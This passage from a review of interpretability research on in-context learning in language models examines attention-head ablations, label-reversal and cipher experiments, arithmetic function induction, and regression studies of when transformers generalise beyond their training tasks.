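Yang and colleagues added up each head's scores over prompts for 50 queries per dataset. A head must therefore favor the right label fairly consistently to get a high learning score, but its outputs can still be very small. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, avoids this problem by separately reporting how strongly each head contributes to a task-related space and how closely the head's output points toward it.

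Yang and colleagues also argue mathematically for the recognition score. If the spaces spanned by other sets of words pointed in random directions, the output of a head with a high score would probably point more toward the labels than toward any other set. However, this probability depends on the share of the head's output in the label space, while the score is an absolute length, so a very large output can score high with only a small share in that space.

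Yang and colleagues show that words with related meanings have overlapping unembedding vectors. They took 18 words of praise and blame, such as "delightful" and "regrettable", and projected each word's unembedding vector onto the space spanned by the other 17. In all six models, these projections were significantly longer than projections onto the space spanned by 17 random words. They take this as support for their method, since heads found with the labels "positive" and "negative" should also matter when the labels are "favourable" and "unfavourable". In five of the six models, removing such heads hurt performance under the new labels more than removing heads found by direct logit attribution. But the overlap also implies that a recognition head may promote words of judgment in general, including many that aren't among the prompt's labels.

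### What happens without these heads?

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues repeated most of them on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, all released in 2023 or 2024. The seven datasets covered film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, question types, and natural language inference, and each prompt had eight demonstrations. For each dataset, the researchers removed the 3 percent of heads with the highest recognition or learning scores, about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama 3 8B.

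Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and the share of answers that were permitted labels, right or wrong. Without the recognition heads, this share fell from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent. Without the learning heads, it fell by only about 10 points, while accuracy fell by about 30. According to Yang and colleagues, the model without learning heads was in effect guessing among the permitted labels, which would give an average accuracy of about 40 percent on these datasets. The results were similar for the other five models.

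The choice of 3 percent made little difference. Yang and colleagues tried every cutoff from 1 to 10 percent and saw the same contrast in Llama 3 8B. The effects grew as they removed more heads, so neither result depends on a few exceptional heads.

These results show that a model can lose much of its ability to choose between labels and still answer with a label. They don't show whether a model that often fails to answer with a label can still choose between them. Accuracy can't exceed the share of permitted answers, so once that share is 20 percent, accuracy is low even if the model can still tell praise from complaint. Testing this would require removing the recognition heads and comparing only the scores of "positive" and "negative".

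Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, claims to have shown a separation in both directions, using activation patching on nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters. Patching late MLPs transferred the type of task between prompts at a rate of 100 percent, and patching hidden states transferred specific pairings of inputs and outputs at a rate of 62 percent. These results give some support for two mechanisms, but they don't confirm that different attention heads are responsible, because Kim patched MLPs and whole hidden states rather than individual heads.

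Yang and colleagues tested their division further by changing the prompt. In one test they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, turning "I like it" into something like "tkl iieI", but kept the labels. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads did as much damage as before. In the other test they kept the texts but replaced the labels with numbers, such as "0" for "negative" and "1" for "positive". Removing the recognition heads then made hardly any difference, while removing the learning heads did about as much damage as with ordinary labels.

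Their explanation for the second test is that the recognition heads promote the ordinary labels, which are no longer the permitted answers. This is hard to square with another of their results. They took the recognition heads they had found with film reviews, labeled "positive" and "negative", and removed them while the model did other tasks. In the three Llama models, both accuracy and the share of permitted answers fell to nearly zero on two inference datasets whose labels are words such as "true" and "false". (The effect was weaker in the Qwen models, and Yi 34B was affected on different datasets.)

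If the same heads also help produce "true" and "false", they are not specific to sentiment words, and it isn't obvious why they wouldn't help produce "0" and "1". The models may use different heads for digits and words, but the experiments don't test this.

Another experiment also suggests that recognition heads are shared across tasks. Yang and colleagues combined two tasks in one prompt, with demonstrations such as "France, big → Paris, small", and identified the heads for capitals and for opposites separately. Removing the recognition heads for either task clearly harmed performance on the other, while removing the learning heads for one hardly affected the other. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two tasks' scores was 0.84 for recognition and 0.30 for learning.

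### Are induction heads recognition heads?

Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads contribute to in-context learning mainly through label-space recognition, by copying "negative" and "positive" alike without favoring either.

Induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with learning heads. On average, the top 10 percent of induction heads ranked at about the top 20 percent of all heads for recognition, but only at about the top 50 percent for learning, which is what a random selection of heads would average. Removing the induction heads had much the same effect as removing the recognition heads, in that the model mostly stopped answering with labels.

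Part of this overlap may follow from how they identified induction heads. They added up each head's attention from the final colon to the label words and took the top 3 percent of heads. They didn't require a head to continue a repeated sequence, which is how Olsson and colleagues define induction heads. If a head attends to "positive" and "negative" and passes on information from those words, its output will tend to point toward them, so it will also have a high recognition score.

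Induction heads and recognition heads are mostly different heads. Yang and colleagues describe induction heads as a subset of recognition heads, but in Llama 3 8B the top induction heads are at layer 16.7 on average and the top recognition heads at layer 26.2. Each list contains 3 percent of the model's heads, so their average depths couldn't differ this much if the lists largely overlapped.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used the stricter test on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measured how much each head attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed its first occurrence. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from correctly labeled prompts, and measured how much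 this raised the probability of the right answer. They then compared the top 2 percent of heads on each measure.

Seven of the 12 models had no head on both lists, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. Yang and colleagues inaccurately cite this study as having found a strong overlap. Yin and Steinhardt did find a correlation, since function vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

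This correlation can make induction heads look more important than they are. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell only about as much as it did with random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads.

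Olsson and colleagues used a looser measure, which was how much next-word prediction improves as a text gets longer. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' evidence may therefore be sound for long texts in general but have little bearing on doing a task from ten examples.

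Differences between the tasks may partly explain the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. Yin and Steinhardt say the answers to their queries aren't in the prompt, so copying an earlier word wouldn't produce them. In Yang and colleagues' classification tasks, the answer is one of the labels in the demonstrations, so heads that copy label words should be more useful. Neither study tests this explanation. Repeating the classification experiment and removing only the induction heads with low recognition scores would help test it.

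### Alignment and rotation

Yang and colleagues also describe the effect of each kind of head geometrically. Recognition heads turn the hidden state toward the space of the labels, and learning heads rotate it within that space toward the correct label.

In the three-entry example, suppose the hidden state is (1, 1, 4). The label space is the plane of the first two entries, so most of the state's length lies outside it. The cosine of the angle between the state and the plane is 0.33, where 1 would mean that the state lies entirely in the plane. The two labels have equal scores.

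If a recognition head adds (2, 2, 0), the state becomes (3, 3, 4). The cosine rises to 0.73, but the labels are still tied. If a learning head adds (0.6, −0.6, 1) instead, the state becomes (1.6, 0.4, 5). The cosine hardly changes, at 0.31, but "positive" is now 1.2 ahead. Within the plane, the state's angle from "positive" has fallen from 45 degrees, halfway between the labels, to 14 degrees.

The researchers looked for this pattern by adding the summed outputs of the top heads to a hidden state from three-quarters of the way through the network. The recognition heads' outputs moved the state closer to the label space. The learning heads' outputs widened the gap between the right label and the wrong ones but didn't move the state closer to the label space as a whole.

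Yang and colleagues chose the recognition heads because their outputs had a large component in the label space, so we would expect adding those outputs to increase the hidden state's alignment with that space. Removing heads is a more informative test because it also affects what later layers compute. When the top three recognition heads in every layer were removed, the hidden state no longer gradually aligned with the label space. Removing the top three learning heads per layer instead eliminated most of the gap between labels. Removing three random heads per layer had a negligible effect.

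### Do the learning heads learn from the examples?

Yang and colleagues' recognition heads recognize only the label space. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses the term differently. It studies small transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, and the output of a "task recognition head" identifies which of these processes generated the sequence. This is much closer to recognition in the Bayesian sense, and such a head wouldn't necessarily score high on Yang and colleagues' test.

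The name "learning heads" is more doubtful. Recognition heads attend to the demonstrations' labels more than other heads do, while learning heads attend mostly to the query. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning heads extract the query's meaning so that the model can match it to a label. But with ordinary labels, a head that favors "positive" when the query contains "gladly" would also get a high learning score, even if it does so purely because of pretraining, and removing it would lower accuracy.

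Removing the learning heads barely reduced accuracy when the demonstrations were scrambled, which is some evidence that the examples matter. The query was still readable and the labels were still "positive" and "negative", so heads that applied a mapping from pretraining should have remained useful. Alternatively, scrambling may have already reduced the model to guessing, leaving little accuracy to lose.

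The results with numbered labels suggest a more specific role for these heads. They remained important even though a push away from "negative" and toward "positive" doesn't help a model choose between "0" and "1". They may have supplied the query's class, which later layers then converted into whichever label the demonstrations paired with that class. In the three-entry example, that information would be in the third entry, which the learning score ignores but an ablation removes. This is an inference, but it fits Gao and Gao's finding that models handle invented labels by comparing the query's class with the class of each demonstration. A head may identify the query's class using only what it learned in pretraining, even when the model as a whole is learning new label names.

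Yang and colleagues also swapped the demonstrations' labels, so that praise was labeled "negative" and complaints were labeled "positive". Removing the learning heads then raised accuracy. The meaning of this result depends on which answers counted as correct, which their description doesn't specify.

If the true labels counted as correct, the heads had helped the model follow the swapped examples, and removing them moved the model back toward guessing. Heads that only identify the query's class could also have this effect, because the model needs to know the class to give the opposite label. If the swapped labels counted as correct, the heads had favored the ordinary labels despite the examples, so they would carry the pretraining prior, the opposite of what their name suggests.

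A control used in later work would help settle this. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) also measures how far each head's output favors the correct label over the incorrect one, but subtracts the average result after shuffling the demonstrations' labels. A head that favors "positive" whenever "gladly" appears would do so under any pairing, so the subtraction would remove its contribution. The remaining score depends on which input goes with which label. The study also changes the demonstrated rule to test whether a head supports or suppresses the answer, which the recognition score can't show. Its models have only 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have applied the control to Yang and colleagues' learning heads.

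### Why are the recognition heads so deep?

In all six models, the recognition heads are in considerably later layers than the learning heads. The table shows the average layer of the top 3 percent of heads of each kind across the seven datasets.

| Model | Layers | Learning heads | Induction heads | Recognition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.1 |
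| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 14.5 | 15.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 28 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 56.8 |
| Yi 34B | 60 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 47.2 |

Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding vectors to the hidden states at each layer to explain why a model would learn a task ten layers before recognizing it. The right label moved ahead of the wrong ones after only a few layers, but unrelated words still outscored all the labels until much later. For example, a model can score "positive" above "negative" while scoring "The" above both. The right label's early lead may depend little on the demonstrations, since a word like "superb" in the query is related to "positive" in any text.

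The depths of the recognition heads seem to conflict with the masking experiments. Sia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B can translate without attending to the examples after about layer 13 to 16. In the same model, recognition heads are at layer 26 on average. A mask from layer 16 onwards would prevent a head at that depth from reading any label words in the examples, yet when such heads are removed, the model usually fails to give a permitted answer.

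The two methods measure different events, which resolves some of the conflict. Masking shows by which layer the model has taken what it needs from the demonstrations, while the recognition score shows where it uses that information to raise the scores of particular words. By layer 16, the hidden states could already indicate that a sentiment label should come next, and later heads could turn this into higher scores for "positive" and "negative" without attending to the examples again.

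Yang and colleagues' ablations don't rule this out. Their recognition heads attend to the demonstrations' labels more than other heads do, but only with a small part of their total attention. Ablating a head removes everything it contributes, including any information it took from the query or the final colon. The large drop in permitted answers therefore shows that the heads are necessary, but not that their late reading of the examples is necessary.

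The type of task may explain the rest. In classification, the answer is already in the prompt, so a model can wait until its late layers to copy a label word. In translation, the French words in the examples are usually not the ones the model needs, so attending to them in late layers would help little once it has identified the target language. This is also an inference, since neither study compared the two kinds of task. Gao and Gao's results are consistent with it, because the heads that read invented labels from the demonstrations in Qwen3-4B were in the second half of the network.

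The depth of the learning heads does not raise this problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, they are at layer 17 on average, just after the point where the model can translate without the examples. They attend mostly to the query, which Sia and colleagues found the model still needs for many layers after that point.

Researchers could test the two explanations by hiding the demonstrations in a film-review prompt from layer 16 onwards in Llama 3.1 8B and counting how often the model still answers with a permitted label. If it rarely does, classification requires access to the examples in the later layers, whereas if it usually does, the recognition heads use information that has already reached the query. Running the same test on prompts about countries and capitals, where the answer is a single word that isn't in the prompt, would show whether the result depends on copying. No published study seems to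 have run either test.

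## What happens inside the model when the mapping is new?

Demonstrations can depart from what a model learned in pretraining by giving the answers new names, by reversing the usual answers, or by following a rule that pretraining did not supply. Here is a short prompt for each:

| What is new | Demonstrations | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The names of the answers | The plot dragged → bar; A warm, funny film → foo | I would watch it again → | foo |
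| Which answer goes with which class | The plot dragged → positive; A warm, funny film → negative | I would watch it again → | negative |
| The rule | 1 + 1 = 3; 2 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = | 7 |

When the answers are renamed, as in Pan and colleagues' ABSTRACT setting, the model can already tell praise from complaint and only has to learn which label goes with each. When the answers are reversed, its pretraining prior favors the wrong label. In the arithmetic prompt, the model has to infer an extra step, adding one to the sum, and it can't copy the answer because 7 isn't in the prompt.

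### Renamed answers

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) proposed in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* that a model handles renamed answers in two steps. It first works out the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words (inference), then converts it into the words the prompt uses (verbalization). They tested this by splicing together two runs of the same model.

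Their main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One prompt used the labels "true" and "false", and the answer to its query was "true". The other prompt replaced "true" with "cat" and "false" with "dog", and the answer to its query, a different pair of sentences, was "dog". The researchers saved the last token's hidden state at one layer of the first run and inserted it at the same layer of the second. The later layers of the second run then processed the hidden state from the first run but could still attend to the demonstrations labeled "cat" and "dog".

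If the inserted state contains the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the labels, the spliced run should output "cat". Neither run gives that answer alone. The result in Gemma 7B, which has 28 layers, depended on where the researchers made the swap:

| Layer of the swap | Usual output | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | "dog" | The state doesn't yet contain a usable answer |
| 18 to 20 | "cat", at least 70 percent of the time with nearly every set of labels | The state contains the answer but not its name |
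| 21 to 27 | increasingly "true" | The model has already converted the answer into a word |

Tao and colleagues found a similar sequence in Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and with film reviews and news topics. With news topics, the spliced model sometimes gave a word that was in neither set of labels but fit the article's topic, such as "science" or "politics". They mostly tested settings where the model was right more than 70 percent of the time, so the results don't explain why renaming sometimes fails.

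The inserted state might have contained only the meaning of the two sentences, with the second run computing the answer from it. To check, the researchers gave the first run a different task on the same kind of sentences, such as identifying the type of text they came from, and kept the original task in the second run. The spliced model still tended to give the first run's answer, so the state must have contained the result of that task. This evidence is weaker because the prompts needed written instructions and the success rate varied more between tasks.

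The experiments suggest that a renamed task is a known task plus a newly learned output code. They don't show how the model learns the code, but it could use the class-matching lookup that Gao and Gao traced. The layers involved are also at similar depths. Gemma's layers 18 to 20 are about two-thirds of the way through the network, and Qwen3-4B reads invented labels in layers 21 to 29 of 36. In Qwen3-4B, two heads in layers 22 and 23 account for 40 percent of the effect of changing the query's class.

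The lookup also needs more than one example of each class, even though one is enough to determine the names. The model gave the right label only about 20 percent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. Gao and Gao traced this to a signal that some label has occurred twice. Without that signal, the heads that read labels attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. When the researchers added the signal artificially, those heads shifted their attention away from the first token. The model therefore seems to run a procedure learned in pretraining that starts only when the prompt looks like a list of examples.

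Task recognition can explain how the model sorts the queries into classes, which is most of the problem, but not how it learns the label for each class.

### Reversed answers

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested whether models would follow reversed labels. According to Tao and colleagues, smaller models ignored the reversed labels and kept to their priors, while larger ones used them. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) states that models of GPT-3's size can eventually adopt the reversed mapping but smaller ones cannot.

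Later results make the divide less sharp. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters improved on reversed labels when given examples. However, a model that starts out giving the ordinary answers scores very low on a reversed task, so it can improve a lot and still give the reversed answer less than half the time.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the layers where reversed labels take effect. They used 14 classification datasets and 11 models, the newest of which was Llama 2 7B. In tasks with more than two classes, they rotated the labels so that each class always got the label of another. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with these labels than with correct ones, and 15 points lower with random labels. In the tasks with more than two classes,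 it also chose the wrong label implied by the demonstrations about twice as often as it did without them, so it had picked up the false mapping and wasn't just making random errors.

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the final token at every layer and checked whether the correct label scored higher than the others. In the early layers, correct and false demonstrations gave similar accuracy. At a certain depth, which they call the critical layer, accuracy began to rise with correct demonstrations and fall with false ones. In the 28-layer GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It came at layer 9 in Pythia 6.9B and at layers 13 to 17 in Llama 2 7B.

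When the demonstrations were false, reading GPT-J's answer at layer 16 gave better accuracy than running the whole model on all but one dataset. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. To find its source, they removed either the attention heads or the MLPs from the later layers. With false demonstrations, average accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Full model | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs |
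|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads recovered 10 points and lowered accuracy with correct demonstrations by only about 1. GPT2-XL improved by about 4 points and the largest model didn't improve at all, so most of the evidence against late heads comes from GPT-J.

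Halawi and colleagues next looked for individual heads that copy false labels. Such a head should attend to the labels of examples from the query's class, so they scored each head by

$$\text{attention to labels of the query's class}-\frac{\text{attention to all other labels}}{\text{number of classes}-1}$$

"Labels of the query's class" here means the labels that follow inputs of that class, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the query is "beet" and the demonstrations label vegetables as "sport". With three classes, a head that gives half its attention to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" and a total of a tenth to the labels of the other two classes scores 0.5 − 0.1/2, or 0.45. A head that attends equally to the labels of all three classes scores zero.

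The heads' scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer. The researchers removed the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J, about 1 percent of the total. On average, this closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations and had little effect on accuracy with correct ones. Removing five random heads barely helped. They had chosen the heads using only a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, so the effect on 14 other datasets suggests that the heads' role is not specific to one task. When only half the labels were false, however, removing the heads closed only about 15 percent of the gap on average, and on some datasets the gap widened.

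Halawi and colleagues call these false induction heads, but the score doesn't require the labels to be false. On the toy dataset, the five heads strongly raised the label implied by the demonstrations over the true one. With correct demonstrations, the same operation would support the right answer, but removing the heads may do little harm because the pretraining prior already favors that answer.

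If so, these heads might do the same job for reversed labels as for invented ones. Halawi and colleagues doubt that the model treats reversed labels as new names. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on film reviews, accuracy at the early layers no longer exceeded chance. But this difference would also appear if the later heads worked identically in both cases. A hidden state that represents praise will tend to make the word "Positive" more likely even before the model processes any labels, whereas nothing connects it to "A". The control therefore shows that prior associations affect what the logit lens can decode from early layers, but not whether the model follows the demonstrations through the same mechanism in both cases.

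Gao and Gao offer a way to separate the two influences in newer models. They used the same prompts with labels that named the classes, such as "animal" and "food", and with those labels swapped. They measured how far the demonstrated label was ahead of the other one in log probability. Calling this margin $M$, they split it into

$$R=\frac{M_{\text{ordinary}}+M_{\text{swapped}}}{2},\qquad P=\frac{M_{\text{ordinary}}-M_{\text{swapped}}}{2}$$

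$R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that follows the words' ordinary meanings. In Qwen3-4B, the margin with ordinary labels was 5.4 and $R$ was about 2.9, so $P$ was about 2.5. The two parts add up when the labels are ordinary, giving odds of more than 200 to 1 in favor of the demonstrated label, but nearly cancel when the labels are swapped, leaving odds of less than 2 to 1. Values were similar in SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2.

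A model of this size therefore responds to reversed labels, even when its answers look close to guessing. The demonstrations have a large effect, but the prior is about as strong. Gao and Gao also report that, in one model family, the margin with swapped labels rises with size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, as does the influence of heads that suppress a word's ordinary meaning. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding but suggests a shift in the balance between the demonstrations and the prior more than an ability that small models lack.

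A model can follow reversed labels only by using the input-label pairs, so this isn't recognition as Pan and colleagues define it. The Bayesian account can still explain it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a belief-updating formula closely predicted how often a model gave reversed labels for financial news. The model needed many more examples to reverse labels than to take on a persona, as expected if its prior against reversal were stronger.

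### Rules that pretraining did not supply

Sequences of random tokens almost certainly did not appear in pretraining, so a model can't complete them from memory. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used such sequences to test Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and several Llama 3 models. In one task, the model had to give the token at a fixed position in a sequence of four. In another, it had to label sequences by which of two tokens they contained, for example "gluten" for any sequence containing "ids".

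| Task | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence | 99.9% | 100% |
| Give the first of four tokens | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Give the second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Give the third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Give the last | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Label by content, no distracting tokens | 99.4% | 100% |
| Label by content, ten distracting tokens | 66.9% | 71.8% |

The models clearly do more than recall text. But Pythia 12B hardly learned the rule "give the second token", since picking one of the four tokens at random would give 25 percent. That rule is no more complicated than "give the last". The models may have relied on general behaviors from pretraining, such as copying the most recent token, and used the examples to select one. The labeling task is better evidence of learning, because only the pairs connect "ids" with "gluten".

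Niu and colleagues also found that models copied sequences of rare tokens less reliably. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy correlated at −0.76 with a token's position in the vocabulary list, where later tokens tend to be rarer. They conclude that in-context learning is neither memorization nor a symbolic algorithm that works on any token. The conclusion about algorithms is less secure, because a general copying procedure could also fail on tokens the model represents poorly.

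One analysis split Pythia 12B's last hidden state into 5,120 directions and measured how much each one raised the score of the correct token. In all six tasks tested, a few directions alone could produce much of the increase. This method shows where the finished answer is, but by then the model has already applied the rule, so the analysis doesn't reveal how the model infers it.

*ICL CIPHERS* by Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) makes the inputs new instead of the labels. The researchers replaced some of the words in each text with unrelated words. In the reversible cipher, every "love" might become "today", so a model could in principle work out the original text. In the irreversible one, a random word replaced each occurrence, which left nothing to decode. Both ciphers affected the same words, so Fang and colleagues treat the difference in accuracy between them as a measure of learning.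 With 20 demonstrations, two of the models scored as follows:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, irreversible | Llama 3.1 8B, reversible | Qwen2.5 7B, irreversible | Qwen2.5 7B, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 58.3% | 63.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 64.7% | 72.3% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 29.7% | 31.9% | 52.8% | 62.3% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 53.7% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

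Across these models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the reversible cipher gave higher accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons. With 50 demonstrations, its advantage for Llama on Amazon reviews grew to about 10 points. Llama 3.1 70B did better than the smaller version on both ciphers, but the gap between the ciphers was no larger.

The gap shows that consistent substitution helps, but not that the model decodes the text. The model could instead learn that reviews containing "today" are usually positive, without connecting "today" to "love". It would still be learning from the pairs, but it would be learning a much simpler mapping.

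Conversely, a model could decode the cipher without using the labels. If "apple" keeps appearing where "school" would make sense, the model could infer the substitution from the surrounding words. It could then apply its ordinary knowledge of sentiment, and shuffling the labels would make no difference. This would satisfy Pan and colleagues' equation for recognition even though the model had learned something new from the prompt. Repeating the experiment with shuffled labels would show how much of the gap depends on which label is paired with which input.

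Fang and colleagues looked for decoding in Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states. They applied the logit lens at the position just before each substituted word and compared how the original and the substitute ranked as the next word. At first the original ranked higher. After the substitution had appeared several times, the substitute ranked higher in the deeper layers. The irreversible cipher showed no such trend.

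The researchers call this evidence promising but weak, and it has a simpler explanation. A word that appears many times in a prompt tends to become more likely for that reason alone, and only the reversible cipher replaces a word with the same substitute every time. To rule out this explanation, they would have to show that "apple" becomes more likely where "school" belongs and not elsewhere in the text.

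Arithmetic experiments give clearer evidence of a rule inside the network. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on sums in which every answer was one too high. All six improved with more examples, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight. In the accuracy tests, the answer to the query never appeared among the answers in the examples, so the models couldn't have copied it.

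The researchers then compared Gemma 2 9B's internal values on these prompts with those on ordinary addition. They traced the extra step to heads that attend to the demonstrations' answers from the final equals sign. Earlier heads pass information from each demonstration's equals sign to the answer after it. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model computes the ordinary sum at the equals sign, such as "2" for 1 + 1, and that these earlier heads detect the difference when "3" follows.

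With 16 demonstrations, Gemma got 86 percent of the altered sums right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of the heads at the final equals sign with their outputs from ordinary addition, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. The first six heads were therefore necessary for the extra step but not for addition itself.

The researchers also added the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally repeat the number, and this made the next number up more likely. The heads had different effects, which amounted to "add one" only when summed: one promoted the next number up, another suppressed the original number, and others promoted all larger digits or suppressed the digit below. Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

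In this case the model extracts an operation from the pairs and applies it to a new query, which is more than renaming a class. Still, addition and adding one are both familiar operations. If the tasks a model already knows include combinations of familiar steps, the Bayesian account can describe the model as selecting the right combination.

In Gao and Gao's experiments, the models failed to learn certain rules based on parity, the third letter of a word, or digits, however many demonstrations they were given. Unlike topic or sentiment, the features these rules required weren't linearly represented at the final token. Accuracy rose from 50 to 71 percent when the researchers inserted the missing class information into the hidden states at both the label words and the query. Inserting it at only one of these places hardly helped. Evidently, the circuit could attach new names to a class only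 if something else had already computed the class. Larger models might be able to construct such features from examples, but this study didn't test that.

### What would a decisive test have to show?

A convincing test would need two prompts with the same inputs and the same answers, differing only in which answer goes with which input. It would also need a rule that is unlikely to be a familiar task and queries whose answers aren't in the prompt. An invented operation on two numbers could meet these conditions. Suppose that *a* § *b* means 3*a* + 7*b* in one prompt and 7*a* + 3*b* in the other:

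| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 § 2 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 § 1 | 13 | 17 |
| 4 § 5 (query) | 47 | 43 |

If every pair of numbers appears in both orders, the two prompts contain the same inputs and the same answers, matched differently. Researchers would first need to find a model that answers new queries correctly under both rules. They could then replace the hidden states at the demonstrations' answers in the first prompt with those from the second. If these states carry the rule, the answer to 4 § 5 should change from 47 to 43, and the answers to other queries should change in the same way. States from a third prompt, with the answers shuffled so that no simple rule fits, should not have this effect. The replacement also should not impair the model's ordinary arithmetic.

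A decisive test of whether a model uses a new rule has to change the rule inside the model and show that its answers change to match. Reading the rule from a hidden state with a probe wouldn't be enough. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models struggled to use new meanings defined in the prompt even when their hidden states encoded them. The most capable closed reasoning models they tested also failed to use new patterns reliably.

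Under the Bayesian account, every formula of the form *ma* + *nb* could still count as a known task, but learning this rule means working out *m* and *n* from the pairs.

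## When in training does each ability appear, and do they use separate circuits?

Nobody can list every task in a language model's pretraining text, so deciding whether a task is new to the model is partly a matter of judgment. Researchers who train a small transformer on artificial tasks generate all the training data themselves, so they know exactly which tasks it contains. They can then calculate the ideal answers for a model that only chooses among those tasks and for one that works out any task of the same kind from the examples. They compare the transformer's answers with both sets throughout training to see which ability it has and when.

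### Choosing among known tasks or solving new ones

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) did this with linear regression. Each task is a list of eight hidden coefficients, *w*. Each example is a list of eight numbers, *x*, and an output, *y*, equal to the inner product of *w* and *x* plus random noise. The network gets up to 16 examples and must predict *y* for a new *x*. The researchers drew *M* tasks from a normal distribution and trained an eight-layer transformer on only those. The standard run used 128 million sequences, whatever the value of *M*.

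A model that only chooses among the training tasks does best with a weighted average of their coefficients:

$$\hat w_{\text{known}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here σ² is the noise variance, and a task gets less weight the further its predictions are from the example outputs. This is the earlier Bayesian formula with *M* equally likely tasks.

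A model prepared for any task from the normal distribution does best with ridge regression, which fits coefficients directly to the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The rows of *X* are the example inputs, *y* lists their outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the coefficients toward zero when there are few examples.

For example, suppose a task has one coefficient, which was 1 or −1 in the training tasks and is 1.5 in the new task. With more examples, the known-task predictor's estimate of the coefficient approaches 1 but can never exceed it, while ridge regression's estimate approaches 1.5.

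With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the known-task predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it increasingly outperformed that predictor on new tasks and approached ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by training on more sequences without adding tasks. This extra training moved the transformer toward the known-task predictor below the threshold and toward ridge regression above it, even though the known-task predictor would have given a lower training loss.

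A smaller, four-layer transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Below that threshold, its predictions first moved toward ridge regression and later turned back toward the known-task predictor. This reversal came later when there were more tasks. A network can therefore improve on new tasks early in training, then lose some of that ability as it memorizes the training tasks.

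The network is "non-Bayesian", as the paper's title puts it, only in that it doesn't use the prior that its finite training set would justify. Ridge regression is itself the Bayesian answer when the coefficients are assumed to come from a normal distribution.

### Re-weighting and shifting

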